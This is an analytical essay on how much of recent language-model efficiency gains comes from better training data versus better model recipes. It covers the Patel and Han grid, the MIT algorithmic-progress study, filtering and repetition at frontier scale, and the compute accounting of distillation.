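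Progress was also uneven. The Pile and the recipe of GPT-NeoX, a 2022 model, both gave results that break the trend, so the change over the whole period is a better guide than the change between any two neighbouring years.

The runs were very small. If Patel and Han used about 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Training Chinchilla took 59,000 times as much compute. At this scale even OpenWebText has enough text for a full run without repetition, so the 12.0× mostly reflects how much a model learns from each token, and very little of it comes from the much larger size of the newer corpora.

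The choice of tests probably inflates the measured gain from data. Ultra-FineWeb selected text by its effect on benchmark scores, many of them from multiple-choice tests like those in OLMES. Some of the 12.0× may therefore come from practice at the question format, as in the MMLU experiments.

The choice of recipes may understate the gain from models. OLMo 2 is a recipe that a careful open developer used in a large run, not the fastest anyone had found. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants cut the training time for a small model by a factor of 31 without changing the training text. Part of that speedup came from faster code, which saves time without reducing the number of operations, and the target was a loss rather than a benchmark score. Still, a grid that ended with a speedrun recipe could give a considerably larger figure for models than 3.7×.

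Patel and Han argue that model research contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. In a large run, the corrections to the parameters can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, and chips can run out of memory. Better placement of normalization layers and better starting values keep training stable, and FlashAttention, a way of organising the attention calculation on the chip, reduces memory use. A developer who couldn't have finished a run of 10²⁵ FLOP without these changes gained a great deal from them, but an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would show almost none of that benefit.

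Their experiment covers only pretraining, and they did not test whether synthetic data can expand a corpus without hurting performance. They also suspect that selecting text carefully matters less for larger models.

### Data's share depends on which change comes first

Patel and Han summarise their result as 3.24 times more efficiency gain from data than from models. That number is the ratio of two multipliers, 12.0 and 3.7, so it does not mean that data contributed about three quarters of the gain. The ratio also depends on the length of the period. If both trends continued at the same rates for another six years, the gains would be 144× and 13.7×, and the ratio would rise to 10.5 even though the balance between data and models had not changed.

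Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn gains that multiply into amounts that add. The two gains multiply to about 44×, and data accounts for 66% of the logarithm of that product. That share stays the same however long the trends continue.

Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57× a year from replacing both the 2019 recipe and corpus with their 2025 versions, which compounds to about 15× over six years. This is less than 44×, so the separate gains must overlap, and there is more than one way to divide the total between them.

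Patel and Han do not state which recipe they held fixed when they measured the data gain, or which corpus they held fixed when they measured the model gain. If both measurements start from the 2019 recipe and corpus, changing the corpus first gives a 12.0× gain, and the new recipe then gives a further 1.25×. Changing the recipe first gives 3.7×, and the new corpus then gives a further 4.0×.

| Order of changes | Gain from data | Gain from models | Data's share of the joint gain, in logarithms |
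|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus first, then recipe | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Recipe first, then corpus | 4.0× | 3.7× | 52% |

Both rows describe the same four models. Neither order is more correct, and real developers changed recipes and corpora a little at a time. If Patel and Han measured each gain with the other ingredient fixed at its 2025 version, the two shares are the same but the orders are swapped. Averaging over the orders, as Ho and colleagues did with Shapley values, gives 72%.

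On these figures, data accounts for somewhere between about half and nine tenths of the measured gain, before allowing for measurement error. "Mostly data" fairly describes the middle of that range but fits the lower end less well.

The overlap may arise because a good corpus and a good recipe partly solve the same problem. A better optimizer may help a model learn from noisy text, which would matter less once a filter has removed the noise. Another possible reason is that gains can depend on the compute budget. With the new corpus, the developer reaches the old score at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the new recipe may save less at that scale than at 10¹⁹. Patel and Han's grid could in principle separate these explanations, but noise in the benchmark scores could also account for part of the gap between 44× and 15×.

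This seems to conflict with their statement that data and model gains are mostly independent. They base it on a linear model in which each corpus and each recipe adds a fixed number of points to the OLMES score. It explains 88% of the variance in the scores. But a simple additive model can fit this well even when the gains overlap heavily, as we can see by converting the gains into doublings of compute:

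| | 2019 corpus | 2025 corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **2019 recipe** | 0 | 3.6 |
| **2025 recipe** | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Suppose that each doubling is worth the same number of points. If the gains were fully independent, the bottom right cell would be 5.5 (3.6 + 1.9) instead of 3.9. Even so, the best additive fit to these four numbers explains more than 93% of their variance, because most of the variance comes from the large difference between the two columns, which an additive model can fit. Its errors are small compared with the whole spread but large compared with the effect of the recipe, which is worth 1.9 doublings on the old corpus and only 0.3 on the new one. The real grid has more corpora and recipes, but the 88% figure is compatible with a joint gain of either 15× or 44×.

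Changes to the model itself can also overlap. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained a model with about 51 million parameters on 300 million tokens of FineWeb. He tested five model-side changes in 16 of their 32 possible combinations and ran each combination with two random seeds. The largest gains mostly added up, and the model with all five changes had the lowest loss. However, a gate on the output of the attention layers lowered the loss by 0.019 when he added it to the plain model but made no detectable difference on average across the 16 combinations. Whether researchers count the gate as an improvement may therefore depend on the order in which they test the changes.

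Muon, a newer optimizer, showed the same effect to a lesser degree. It lowered the loss by about 0.063 in models with ordinary attention and by about 0.038 in models that replaced most attention layers with a form of memory that needs less computation. These figures assume that interactions among three or more changes are negligible, since the 16 combinations can't separate them from interactions between pairs. Dividing progress among individual inventions is therefore difficult for the same reason as dividing it between data and models.

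### How far model changes go without new text

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team at MIT looked for the innovations behind the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. The revised paper accounts for 3,360× of that gain, or 81% on a logarithmic scale, without any contribution from better text. The first version gave 6,930×, a figure that also appears in the abstract of the ICML 2026 listing.

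The team first ran ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.7× to 1.9× |
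| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | below 1.05× |

None of these comes close to explaining a factor of thousands. The gains also overlapped. When the team compared their modern transformer with an LSTM, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. They suggest that an old component performs worse in a recipe designed around its successor than it did in its original recipe. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, they reached less than 100× for small models.

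They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, to see whether the gap between them changed with compute. For the best models at each budget, they fitted these curves:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

The 1.9 is the assumed loss of a perfect predictor. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. Setting the two losses equal gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.9. On these curves, the gain is about 7× at 10¹⁶ FLOP and several hundred at 10²³.

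The yearly rate of progress therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline. If nobody had invented anything after the transformer and developers had only kept enlarging their training runs, their efficiency would still have risen every year relative to the LSTM, but not relative to the transformer.

The second large gain came from dividing compute better between parameters and tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that datasets should grow about as fast as models. The MIT team calculated the reduction in compute with Hoffmann's formula instead of running new experiments. At 10²³ FLOP, the older advice leads to a model with 222 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The formula predicts that a model with about 6 billion parameters trained on 380 billion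 tokens would reach the same loss with about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, or about one-seventh of the compute.

The team counts this as an algorithmic improvement, and it is a different rule for setting up a training run. But the gain can also depend on someone having collected more text. The better division needs five times as many tokens in this example, so a developer without a large enough corpus couldn't have used it.

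In the first version of the paper, the move to transformers and the better division of compute together contributed 2,700× of the 6,930× measured gain, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. The other changes to the model contributed little by comparison.

### What the unexplained factor can't tell us

Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves a factor of about 6.5, but this isn't a justified estimate of how much better data contributed. Neither is the factor of 3.2 left in the first version, which would make data look even less important.

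The team trained every model on C4 and measured its loss on held-out C4 text, so the experiment could not detect gains from better training data. Switching to FineWeb-Edu would probably have registered as a loss of efficiency, since it makes a model worse at predicting C4 text. The 22,000× gain that the team was trying to explain has a similar limitation, because it comes from perplexity on Wikipedia and newspaper text.

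Data is also only one possible explanation for the remaining gap. The paper lists others, including better tokenizers and many smaller innovations. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, cautioned that the team does not claim that data must fill the gap, and certainly not that the gap explains improvements in capabilities more broadly.

The size of the gap is very uncertain too. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the team extended the curves to budgets around a million times larger, an extrapolation Ho calls heroic. To test its effect, they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured. The total gain from model-side changes then ranged from 485×, which would leave a factor of 45 unexplained, to 35,860×, which is more than the whole 22,000×.

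The paper also overstates one disagreement with earlier work. It reports a small-scale gain of 4.7× from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, and contrasts this with a 60× gain that it attributes to Ho and colleagues. Their preprint gives 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×), so the two estimates are compatible. The main disagreement is whether the gain stays the same at larger budgets.

Another complaint is that the team tested too few innovations. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in an online debate about the paper, lists more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek-V3 and other recent models that the ablations left out, including Muon, for which it claims a gain of about 2×. One of the paper's authors replied that the study deliberately covers only 2012 to 2023, the period of the estimate it was meant to explain. That is a reasonable defence, but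 it means the study can't be used to judge how much models contributed after 2023.

### How the two studies fit together

At first sight, one study finds that progress was mostly data and the other explains most of it without data. They asked different questions:

| | Patel and Han | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019 to 2025 | 2012 to 2023 |
| Training text | A different corpus for each year | C4 throughout |
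| Measure of performance | Scores on ten benchmarks | Loss on C4 |
| Compute | Up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, extrapolated to about 10²³ |

The difference in period explains much of the apparent conflict. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which is a transformer, so their comparison starts after the switch to transformers, the largest item on the MIT team's list. The second largest item, a better way of dividing compute, doesn't appear either. By the MIT team's formula, the older way is almost as efficient as the newer one at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han chose a suitable model size for each budget anyway.

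Without those two items, the MIT list for small models consists mainly of refinements to the transformer, which together gave 1.3×. The team also allows about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, but OLMo 2 isn't one. Where the two studies overlap, then, Patel and Han attribute a larger gain to models, 3.7×, even though their headline result favours data. Both studies find that published changes to the transformer saved only a single-digit factor in small training runs.

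Neither result accounts for the speed of progress that forecasters usually assume. A joint gain of 1.57× a year means that compute requirements halve about every 18 months, compared with every 8 months in the estimate by Ho and colleagues. At about 3× a year, the gain over six years would be more than 700×, whereas Patel and Han found 15×. Their figure excludes unpublished recipes and corpora, and it can't include gains that appear only in larger runs. The faster estimate may also be too high, as Whitfill's argument about selection bias suggests. We can't infer much about data's share of the 700× from its share of the 15× until someone repeats the grid with much more compute.

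*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives a rougher comparison. It looks at nanochat, a small open project that matched GPT-2's score on the CORE benchmarks for about $73. OpenAI's original training run cost roughly $43,000, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. The essay suggests that this could come from multiplying 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from running the same operations more efficiently, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from training on FineWeb-Edu instead of the web pages used for GPT-2.

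Without the hardware and the faster code, 40× remains, and data's share of it would be 56% on a logarithmic scale, close to the lower end of the range from Patel and Han's grid. But the essay's factors were chosen to show that the total was plausible, and nobody measured the 8× for data, so the 56% is a weak check on the grid.

The other comparison comes from the comment about untested innovations. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of the compute. Gopher did so even though it used the older, less efficient way of dividing compute between parameters and training tokens. The comment presents this as a large compute multiplier that no published algorithm obviously explains.

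In reply, the essay's author pointed to the training text. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia learned from the Pile, which contains about 100 gigabytes of books, while Gopher's corpus had about 20 times as much book text. Books are full of descriptions of everyday events, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can predict how such events continue, so the explanation is plausible for this test. If it is right, the case is a natural version of Millidge's experiment, because an older recipe trained on better text beat newer recipes trained on worse text. But DeepMind may also have had better unpublished methods, and comparing three families of finished models can't rule that out.

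## Do the gains from filtering hold for frontier-size training runs?

The 12× gain from newer corpora was found in training runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 50 million times as much. At that size, a strict filter may not leave enough text for the run, a problem that rarely arises in small experiments.

### Reading the same text ten times

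Suppose a developer has a pool of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of FineWeb, and wants to train a model on 15 trillion tokens. Without further filtering, the model trains on the pool once. If a filter keeps only the best tenth, the model has to train on the remaining 1.5 trillion tokens ten times. It learns more from each token on the first pass, but less on every later pass.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how fast the value of repeated text falls. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on subsets of C4. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that had read 178 billion fresh tokens once. Returns fell off steeply after about 16 readings, and at 44 readings the loss of some models began to rise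 partway through training. Up to that point, this formula fits the results well:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of readings after the first, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. The constant R\*, which sets how quickly repetition loses its value, came out at about 15. In the example, U is 1.5 trillion and R is 9, so D′ is about 11.7 trillion. The filter is therefore worthwhile if a filtered token is at least 1.3 times as useful for training as an average one (15 trillion/11.7 trillion).

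Longer runs need a much better filter. In this table, the unfiltered run also starts to repeat data once it has used up the pool.

| Length of run (tokens) | Readings of the filtered tenth | Equivalent fresh tokens | Readings of the whole pool | Equivalent fresh tokens | How much better filtered tokens must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | 4 | 5.6 trillion | 0.4 | 6 trillion | 1.1× |
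| 15 trillion | 10 | 11.7 trillion | 1 | 15 trillion | 1.3× |
| 60 trillion | 40 | 22.3 trillion | 4 | 55.8 trillion | 2.5× |
| 150 trillion | 100 | 24.0 trillion | 10 | 116.5 trillion | 4.9× |

The filtered tenth is worth at most 24 trillion fresh tokens, however long the run. Even this limit is optimistic, because the formula doesn't account for the loss getting worse as training continues.

The first experiments to show a filter losing its advantage this way used image–text models. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained models to match images with captions, starting from a pool of 128 million pairs. A popular filter kept about a tenth of them. After 128 million training samples, the model trained on the filtered set had an average accuracy 7.5% higher than the one trained on the whole pool. After about 450 million samples, when each filtered pair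 had been used more than 30 times, the unfiltered pool gave the better model. Goyal and colleagues concluded that choosing a good filter requires knowing how much compute the training run will use. They also warned that the reversal might come much later with a larger pool, because this kind of training compares every image with many captions.

### Repetition in language models

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari et al., 2025) tests almost exactly the case in the worked example. The paper compares training on ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with training on one pass over RefinedWeb, the corpus from which DCLM-Baseline's classifier selects and which is ten times larger. Training on DCLM-Baseline gave better results at every compute budget tested. The largest run trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model on 252 billion tokens, using about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP.

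Repeating DCLM-Baseline came out ahead only after Fang and colleagues increased the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages the model from memorising its text. With the usual setting, going from one reading of the dataset to ten (at the same total number of tokens) lowered the CORE score from 55.0 to 48.9. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-reading score to 52.3.

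This result supports filtering, but it covers only the second row of the table. Better corpora did not stay useful for more readings than worse ones, and Fang and colleagues expect that when text is much scarcer than compute, a few readings of RefinedWeb would beat many readings of DCLM-Baseline. Developers working in languages other than English may face that scarcity sooner. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) finds that strict filtering with repetition also works for German, which has hundreds of billions of tokens of web text instead of trillions, but leaves open whether this holds at industrial scale.

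Filtered corpora also contain more repetition than their size suggests. One version of DCLM-Baseline consisted of 33% near-duplicates, and the share rose to 83% when Fang and colleagues built the corpus from 20 times as many crawl files. Some of this repetition is useful, because pages with many copies tend to be good. Keeping a single copy of each page that appeared at least seven times removed over 96% of the documents, yet training on the remainder gave a CORE score of 45.8, compared with 44.4 for a random sample of the same number of tokens. A developer who is short of text can therefore repeat the best pages several times and use the mediocre ones once. This wastes less than repeating the whole corpus.

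Developers can also repeat only a specialised collection and fill the rest of the run with fresh web text. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, using more than 100 training tokens per parameter. The best number of passes through the collection was 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. The best number rose slightly with model size when the total number of tokens grew in proportion. With a fixed total, larger models overfitted sooner and the best number fell.

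That makes repetition look safer for large models than earlier work had suggested. But in these experiments the supply of distinct specialised text grew with the model, which doesn't happen automatically in practice. A developer who has 100 billion tokens of good mathematics and trains on them no more than six times gets at most 600 billion tokens of training data. That is 4% of a 15-trillion-token run but only 0.4% of a 150-trillion-token run, so most of the data for the larger run has to come from other sources.

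Repeating part of a corpus can also do harm. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that such repetition lowered compute efficiency in models of 34 to 344 million parameters. Those models are very small, though, and the estimates of lost efficiency depend on a curve fitted to only six runs.

### The best filter gets looser as compute grows

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds that larger runs benefit from looser filters even when no page is repeated during training. The study's filter ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. The study compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the tokens over a range of compute budgets.

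| Training compute | Best share of text to keep |
|---|---|
| Below 10²¹ FLOP | 3% |
| Around 10²² FLOP | 10% |
| Above 10²³ FLOP (extrapolated) | 30% |

The study summarises the trend as F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies F by about 1.8. If we extend the formula, F reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute of the largest runs. The study warns that the real curve may bend before that point.

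The pool in this experiment was Nemotron-CC, a corpus that had already been through text extraction, cleaning and deduplication, and that includes 1.9 trillion tokens written by models. Keeping 100% of it is therefore different from training on the raw web. The formula suggests that a frontier developer might drop the final quality classifier, but it has no bearing on whether to keep the earlier steps.

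Mohri and colleagues tested the more extreme option of dropping every filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on the raw and filtered text for increasingly long runs. The raw text produced the worst models at low compute but the best at high compute. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, too few for a fair test, so they also tried 100 million tokens from the same filter, and the raw text still produced better models.

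When the pool was larger, models needed more passes through it before raw text gave better results than filtered text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, raw text overtook text filtered with RefinedWeb's filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three through a 2-billion-token pool, and ten through a 10-billion-token pool. Extrapolating to the 240 trillion tokens collected for *DataComp-LM*, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute of the largest current runs and ten times the level projected for 2030 in a forecast they cite.

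The exact figure is not very reliable, since the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the biggest one they tested. One of their two projections assumes 600 training tokens per parameter. At 10³⁰ FLOP, a model with about 17 trillion parameters would train on the entire crawl roughly 40 times, and nobody knows whether the fortieth pass would still help. But the projection suggests that basic cleaning will keep saving compute for years, even if strict classifiers stop saving it much sooner.

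### Spare capacity and long training runs

The usual explanation for these results is that large models have spare capacity. A small model uses the same few parameters for everything, so learning to predict spam interferes with learning chemistry, whereas a large model can store the patterns of spam separately. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model that can store r independent patterns. If its training data come from k clearly distinguishable sources, each with one pattern, the model can learn every pattern perfectly when r is at least k. If r is smaller, the model may learn junk instead of some useful patterns.

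Their experiments with deliberately bad text fit this explanation. They added web pages with the words in random order, up to eight times as much as the original text. A scrambled page about France still shows that "France" and "Paris" occur together. A model with 15 million parameters did worse with any amount of scrambled text. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with scrambled text than without it, except with the largest amount, where training ended before the model had caught up.

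Spare capacity wouldn't protect a model from text that is well written and false. Mohri and colleagues used another model to check web pages that matched MMLU questions in four subjects. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The ratio of supporting to contradicting pages was higher in the other three subjects. This brief check suggests that convincing falsehoods are too rare on the web to cancel out the benefit of more text, at least for common exam topics.

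Modern training runs are also long relative to model size. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas Mohri and colleagues take 600 as a realistic ratio, following DeepSeek V4. A smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that such training is also the best use of compute when the model will make many attempts at each problem.

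At 600 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train about 370 billion parameters on 220 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, so the run would need nearly 60 passes over it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with the same compute would need 41 trillion tokens, or 11 passes.

Long runs make text scarcer, but for a given amount of compute, a longer run also means a smaller model, which has less spare capacity. The evidence suggests that this second effect matters. In the benchmark-similarity study, the best filter loosened much more gradually when only training length increased than when model size increased too. Fang and colleagues found that models trained on more tokens per parameter could repeat DCLM-Baseline more times before RefinedWeb caught up. Arguing that frontier models hardly need filtering because they are both large and trained for a long time therefore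 means counting some of the same compute twice.

### Could better data steepen the scaling curve?

All this assumes that a filter gives a model a head start that shrinks as compute grows. A better corpus might instead become more valuable in larger runs, if it makes loss fall more steeply with compute. Transformers pull further ahead of LSTMs as compute grows because their loss falls more steeply, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites theoretical work in which the properties of the data determine how steeply loss falls.

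A small change in how steeply loss falls with compute would greatly change the gain at frontier scale. Suppose the reducible part of the loss is proportional to C^−0.050 with an old corpus and C^−0.055 with a new one. The compute-equivalent gain is then proportional to C^0.1, where C is the compute used with the new corpus. A 12× gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP would become about 70× at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the new corpus instead gave C^−0.045, the 12× gain would shrink to about 2×. These exponents are invented, but a difference of that size would be hard to detect in small, noisy experiments.

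In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) made an early case for steepening. They worked out how the error of a perceptron, a very simple classifier, falls as it trains on more examples. With randomly chosen examples, the error is inversely proportional to their number, because each new example mostly repeats information from earlier ones. If an ideal filter keeps only the hardest examples, the error can fall exponentially. They also found that image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet improved faster than usual.

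In the theory, filtering makes error fall more steeply over the long run only if the filter becomes stricter as the pool grows. If the filter always keeps the same fraction, the error falls quickly at first and then settles into the ordinary power law. A stricter filter also keeps fewer examples from a fixed pool, so a developer who uses this strategy for larger and larger language models needs the pool to grow much faster than the training set. The web can't supply that for long. The theory's curve doesn't include the discarded examples, since it shows how error falls with the number of selected ones.

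Practical filters have also fallen short of the theory. Sorscher and colleagues found that most existing methods for ranking examples worked poorly on ImageNet. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, which is where the steeper curve would have to appear. This doesn't apply directly to web text, where keeping the top 10% often works well, probably because the discarded web text is much worse than the discarded ImageNet images.

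For language models, there is more evidence that the gain from filtering shrinks with scale than that it grows. In the benchmark-similarity study, the strictest filter gave the best models at small budgets but fell behind looser filters at larger ones. If strict filtering made models improve faster with scale, its lead should have grown. *DataComp-LM* offers one hint that the gain grows, since DCLM-Baseline's lead over FineWeb-Edu widened when the number of tokens doubled. But that comparison covers a single doubling at one model size, and both corpora had already been strongly filtered.

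The gain from filtering can still be large even if it is shrinking. The largest controlled runs in the benchmark-similarity study used about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens. The pool contained 24 trillion tokens, so even the top tenth was enough to train on without repeating data.

| Text kept from the pool | Average over ten benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
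| All of it | 63.3 | 54.6 |
| Top tenth by DCLM-Baseline's classifier | 64.8 | 63.1 |
| Top tenth by similarity to the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 62.6 |

Filtering clearly helped at this scale, especially on MMLU. The third row overstates the general benefit, because its filter did worse than DCLM-Baseline's classifier across 39 other benchmarks (44.2 compared with 46.3).

These runs still used about 8,000 times less compute than the largest runs. The case for a smaller gain at the frontier rests on a trend measured mostly between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. There is no good estimate of how much of a 12× gain would remain at frontier scale, so assuming that all of it would remain is as wrong as assuming that none would.

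### What developers disclose about their filters

Laboratories that train the largest models could settle much of this, but they publish little about it. Fang and colleagues complain that developers of frontier models are not transparent about how they filter training data, and cite the technical reports for GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The complaint covers Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 even though anyone can download those models' parameters.

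Developers of open models often publish how many tokens they used. The benchmark-similarity study cites reports from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team for a typical total of 15 trillion or more, and notes that the top tenth of Nemotron-CC contains only 630 billion. A 15-trillion-token run on that text alone would repeat it about 24 times. With the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, four passes would be enough, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same data four times works almost as well as training on new data.

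A developer that reports training on 15 trillion tokens could therefore have filtered quite strictly and repeated some of the data. It could equally have filtered loosely and repeated nothing, or included a large share of code, other languages and model-written text. To tell which, we would need to know what fraction of the web text the developer kept and how many times it used each part.

Some developers also change the mix of training text partway through a run. Meta introduced higher-quality data near the end of Llama 3's pretraining, so a single figure for how strictly it filtered would be misleading. In Fang and colleagues' test with a 7-billion-parameter model, saving DCLM-Baseline for the last 10% or 20% of training worked no better than mixing in the same amount from the start. They suggest saving data for the end may help more with smaller, specialised collections.

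Outsiders can't inspect the training data of closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini to check how it was filtered. The public experiments suggest that developers should loosen their filters as training runs grow. OpenAI or Google may have done so, but neither has published a comparison showing how much compute the stricter filter was still saving.

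## How should synthetic, distilled and purchased data be accounted for?

A quality filter selects from pages that people have already written, and running it takes little compute next to a large training run. Developers can also improve their data by having a stronger model write it, by training on a stronger model's predictions, or by paying people for answers and practice tasks. These methods can take a great deal of compute or money, but estimates of algorithmic progress usually count only the compute for a model's own training run. The resulting improvements therefore look like greater efficiency.

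### The teacher's compute

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", which is usually larger. In the strict sense, the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns, not just from the word that appears in the text. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of predicting the missing word in "the beginning of a beautiful ___". The language model BERT assigns the highest probabilities to "day" and "life", followed by words such as "future", "story" and "world". The original text has only one word in that position, so the teacher's probabilities give the student more to learn from. Many people also use "distillation" for training on text that the teacher writes, which doesn't require access to its probabilities.

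DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT and has 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. It averaged 77.0 on nine language tasks, or 97% of BERT's 79.5. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

The 3% is less certain than the 97%. Sanh and colleagues don't say how much compute BERT took. They report that DistilBERT trained for about 90 hours on eight V100 chips, and that RoBERTa, a different model, trained for a day on 1,024. DistilBERT's 720 chip-hours are 2.9% of RoBERTa's 24,576, so the 3% may be a comparison with RoBERTa. The saving relative to BERT could then be much smaller.

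DistilBERT trained on the same text as its teacher, BERT, but it started from half of BERT's layers and learned from BERT's predictions. Starting from random values lowered its average score by 3.69 points, and leaving out BERT's predictions lowered it by 2.96, compared with only 0.31 for leaving out the ordinary task of predicting missing words. Much of what DistilBERT could do therefore depended on compute already used to train BERT.

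Suppose the 3% figure is accurate, 97% of BERT's performance counts as equal performance, and BERT's training compute is 100 units. DistilBERT's own training then takes 3 units. Counting the teacher's predictions adds about 1.7 units, assuming two operations per parameter to run the teacher and six to train the student.

| What the student pays for | Units of compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
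| Its own training | 3.0 | 33× |
| Its training and the teacher's predictions | 4.7 | 21× |
| Both of these, and all of the teacher's training | 104.7 | 0.96× |
| Both, and a tenth of the teacher's training | 14.7 | 6.8× |
| Both, and a hundredth of the teacher's training | 5.7 | 18× |

Distillation saved nothing if BERT existed only to produce DistilBERT, but if a hundred student models share BERT as their teacher, each gets most of the saving. Which row is right depends on what else people do with the teacher, which the arithmetic doesn't include.

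In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula for the student's loss and used it to find the best division of a compute budget between student and teacher. When the budget included training a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gave a lower loss than distillation. When the teacher already existed or had other uses, distillation did better up to a certain amount of compute, beyond which ordinary training matched it. That amount was larger for larger students.

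A better teacher also didn't always produce a better student. Past a certain point, the student could no longer match the teacher's predictions closely, and the student's loss rose. So a developer can't keep gaining more from distillation just by choosing a more expensive teacher.

### Distillation and the best existing model

Effective compute does not work for distilled models, as Anson Ho points out in a note to his essay for Epoch AI. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, and distillation produces an equally capable student with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is 33×. Multiplying the full budget by 33 gives an effective compute of 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that the developer could now train a far better model with 10²⁵ FLOP. But distilling that model would require an equally capable teacher, which nobody has trained.

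So distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a known capability, but it doesn't let developers surpass the best existing model with the same compute budget. In the terms used earlier for benchmark-based estimates, it helps them catch up.

Busbridge and colleagues found, however, that a student model sometimes outperformed its teacher, though ordinary training would have done at least as well with enough compute. A developer can also let a model think at length about a problem, then train it to reach the resulting answer more quickly. Here the teacher is the same model with more computing time, so even the leading laboratory can gain from the method. The gain still requires compute, because the model has to produce the long answers first.

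The savings can be large for followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that learned from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
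| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

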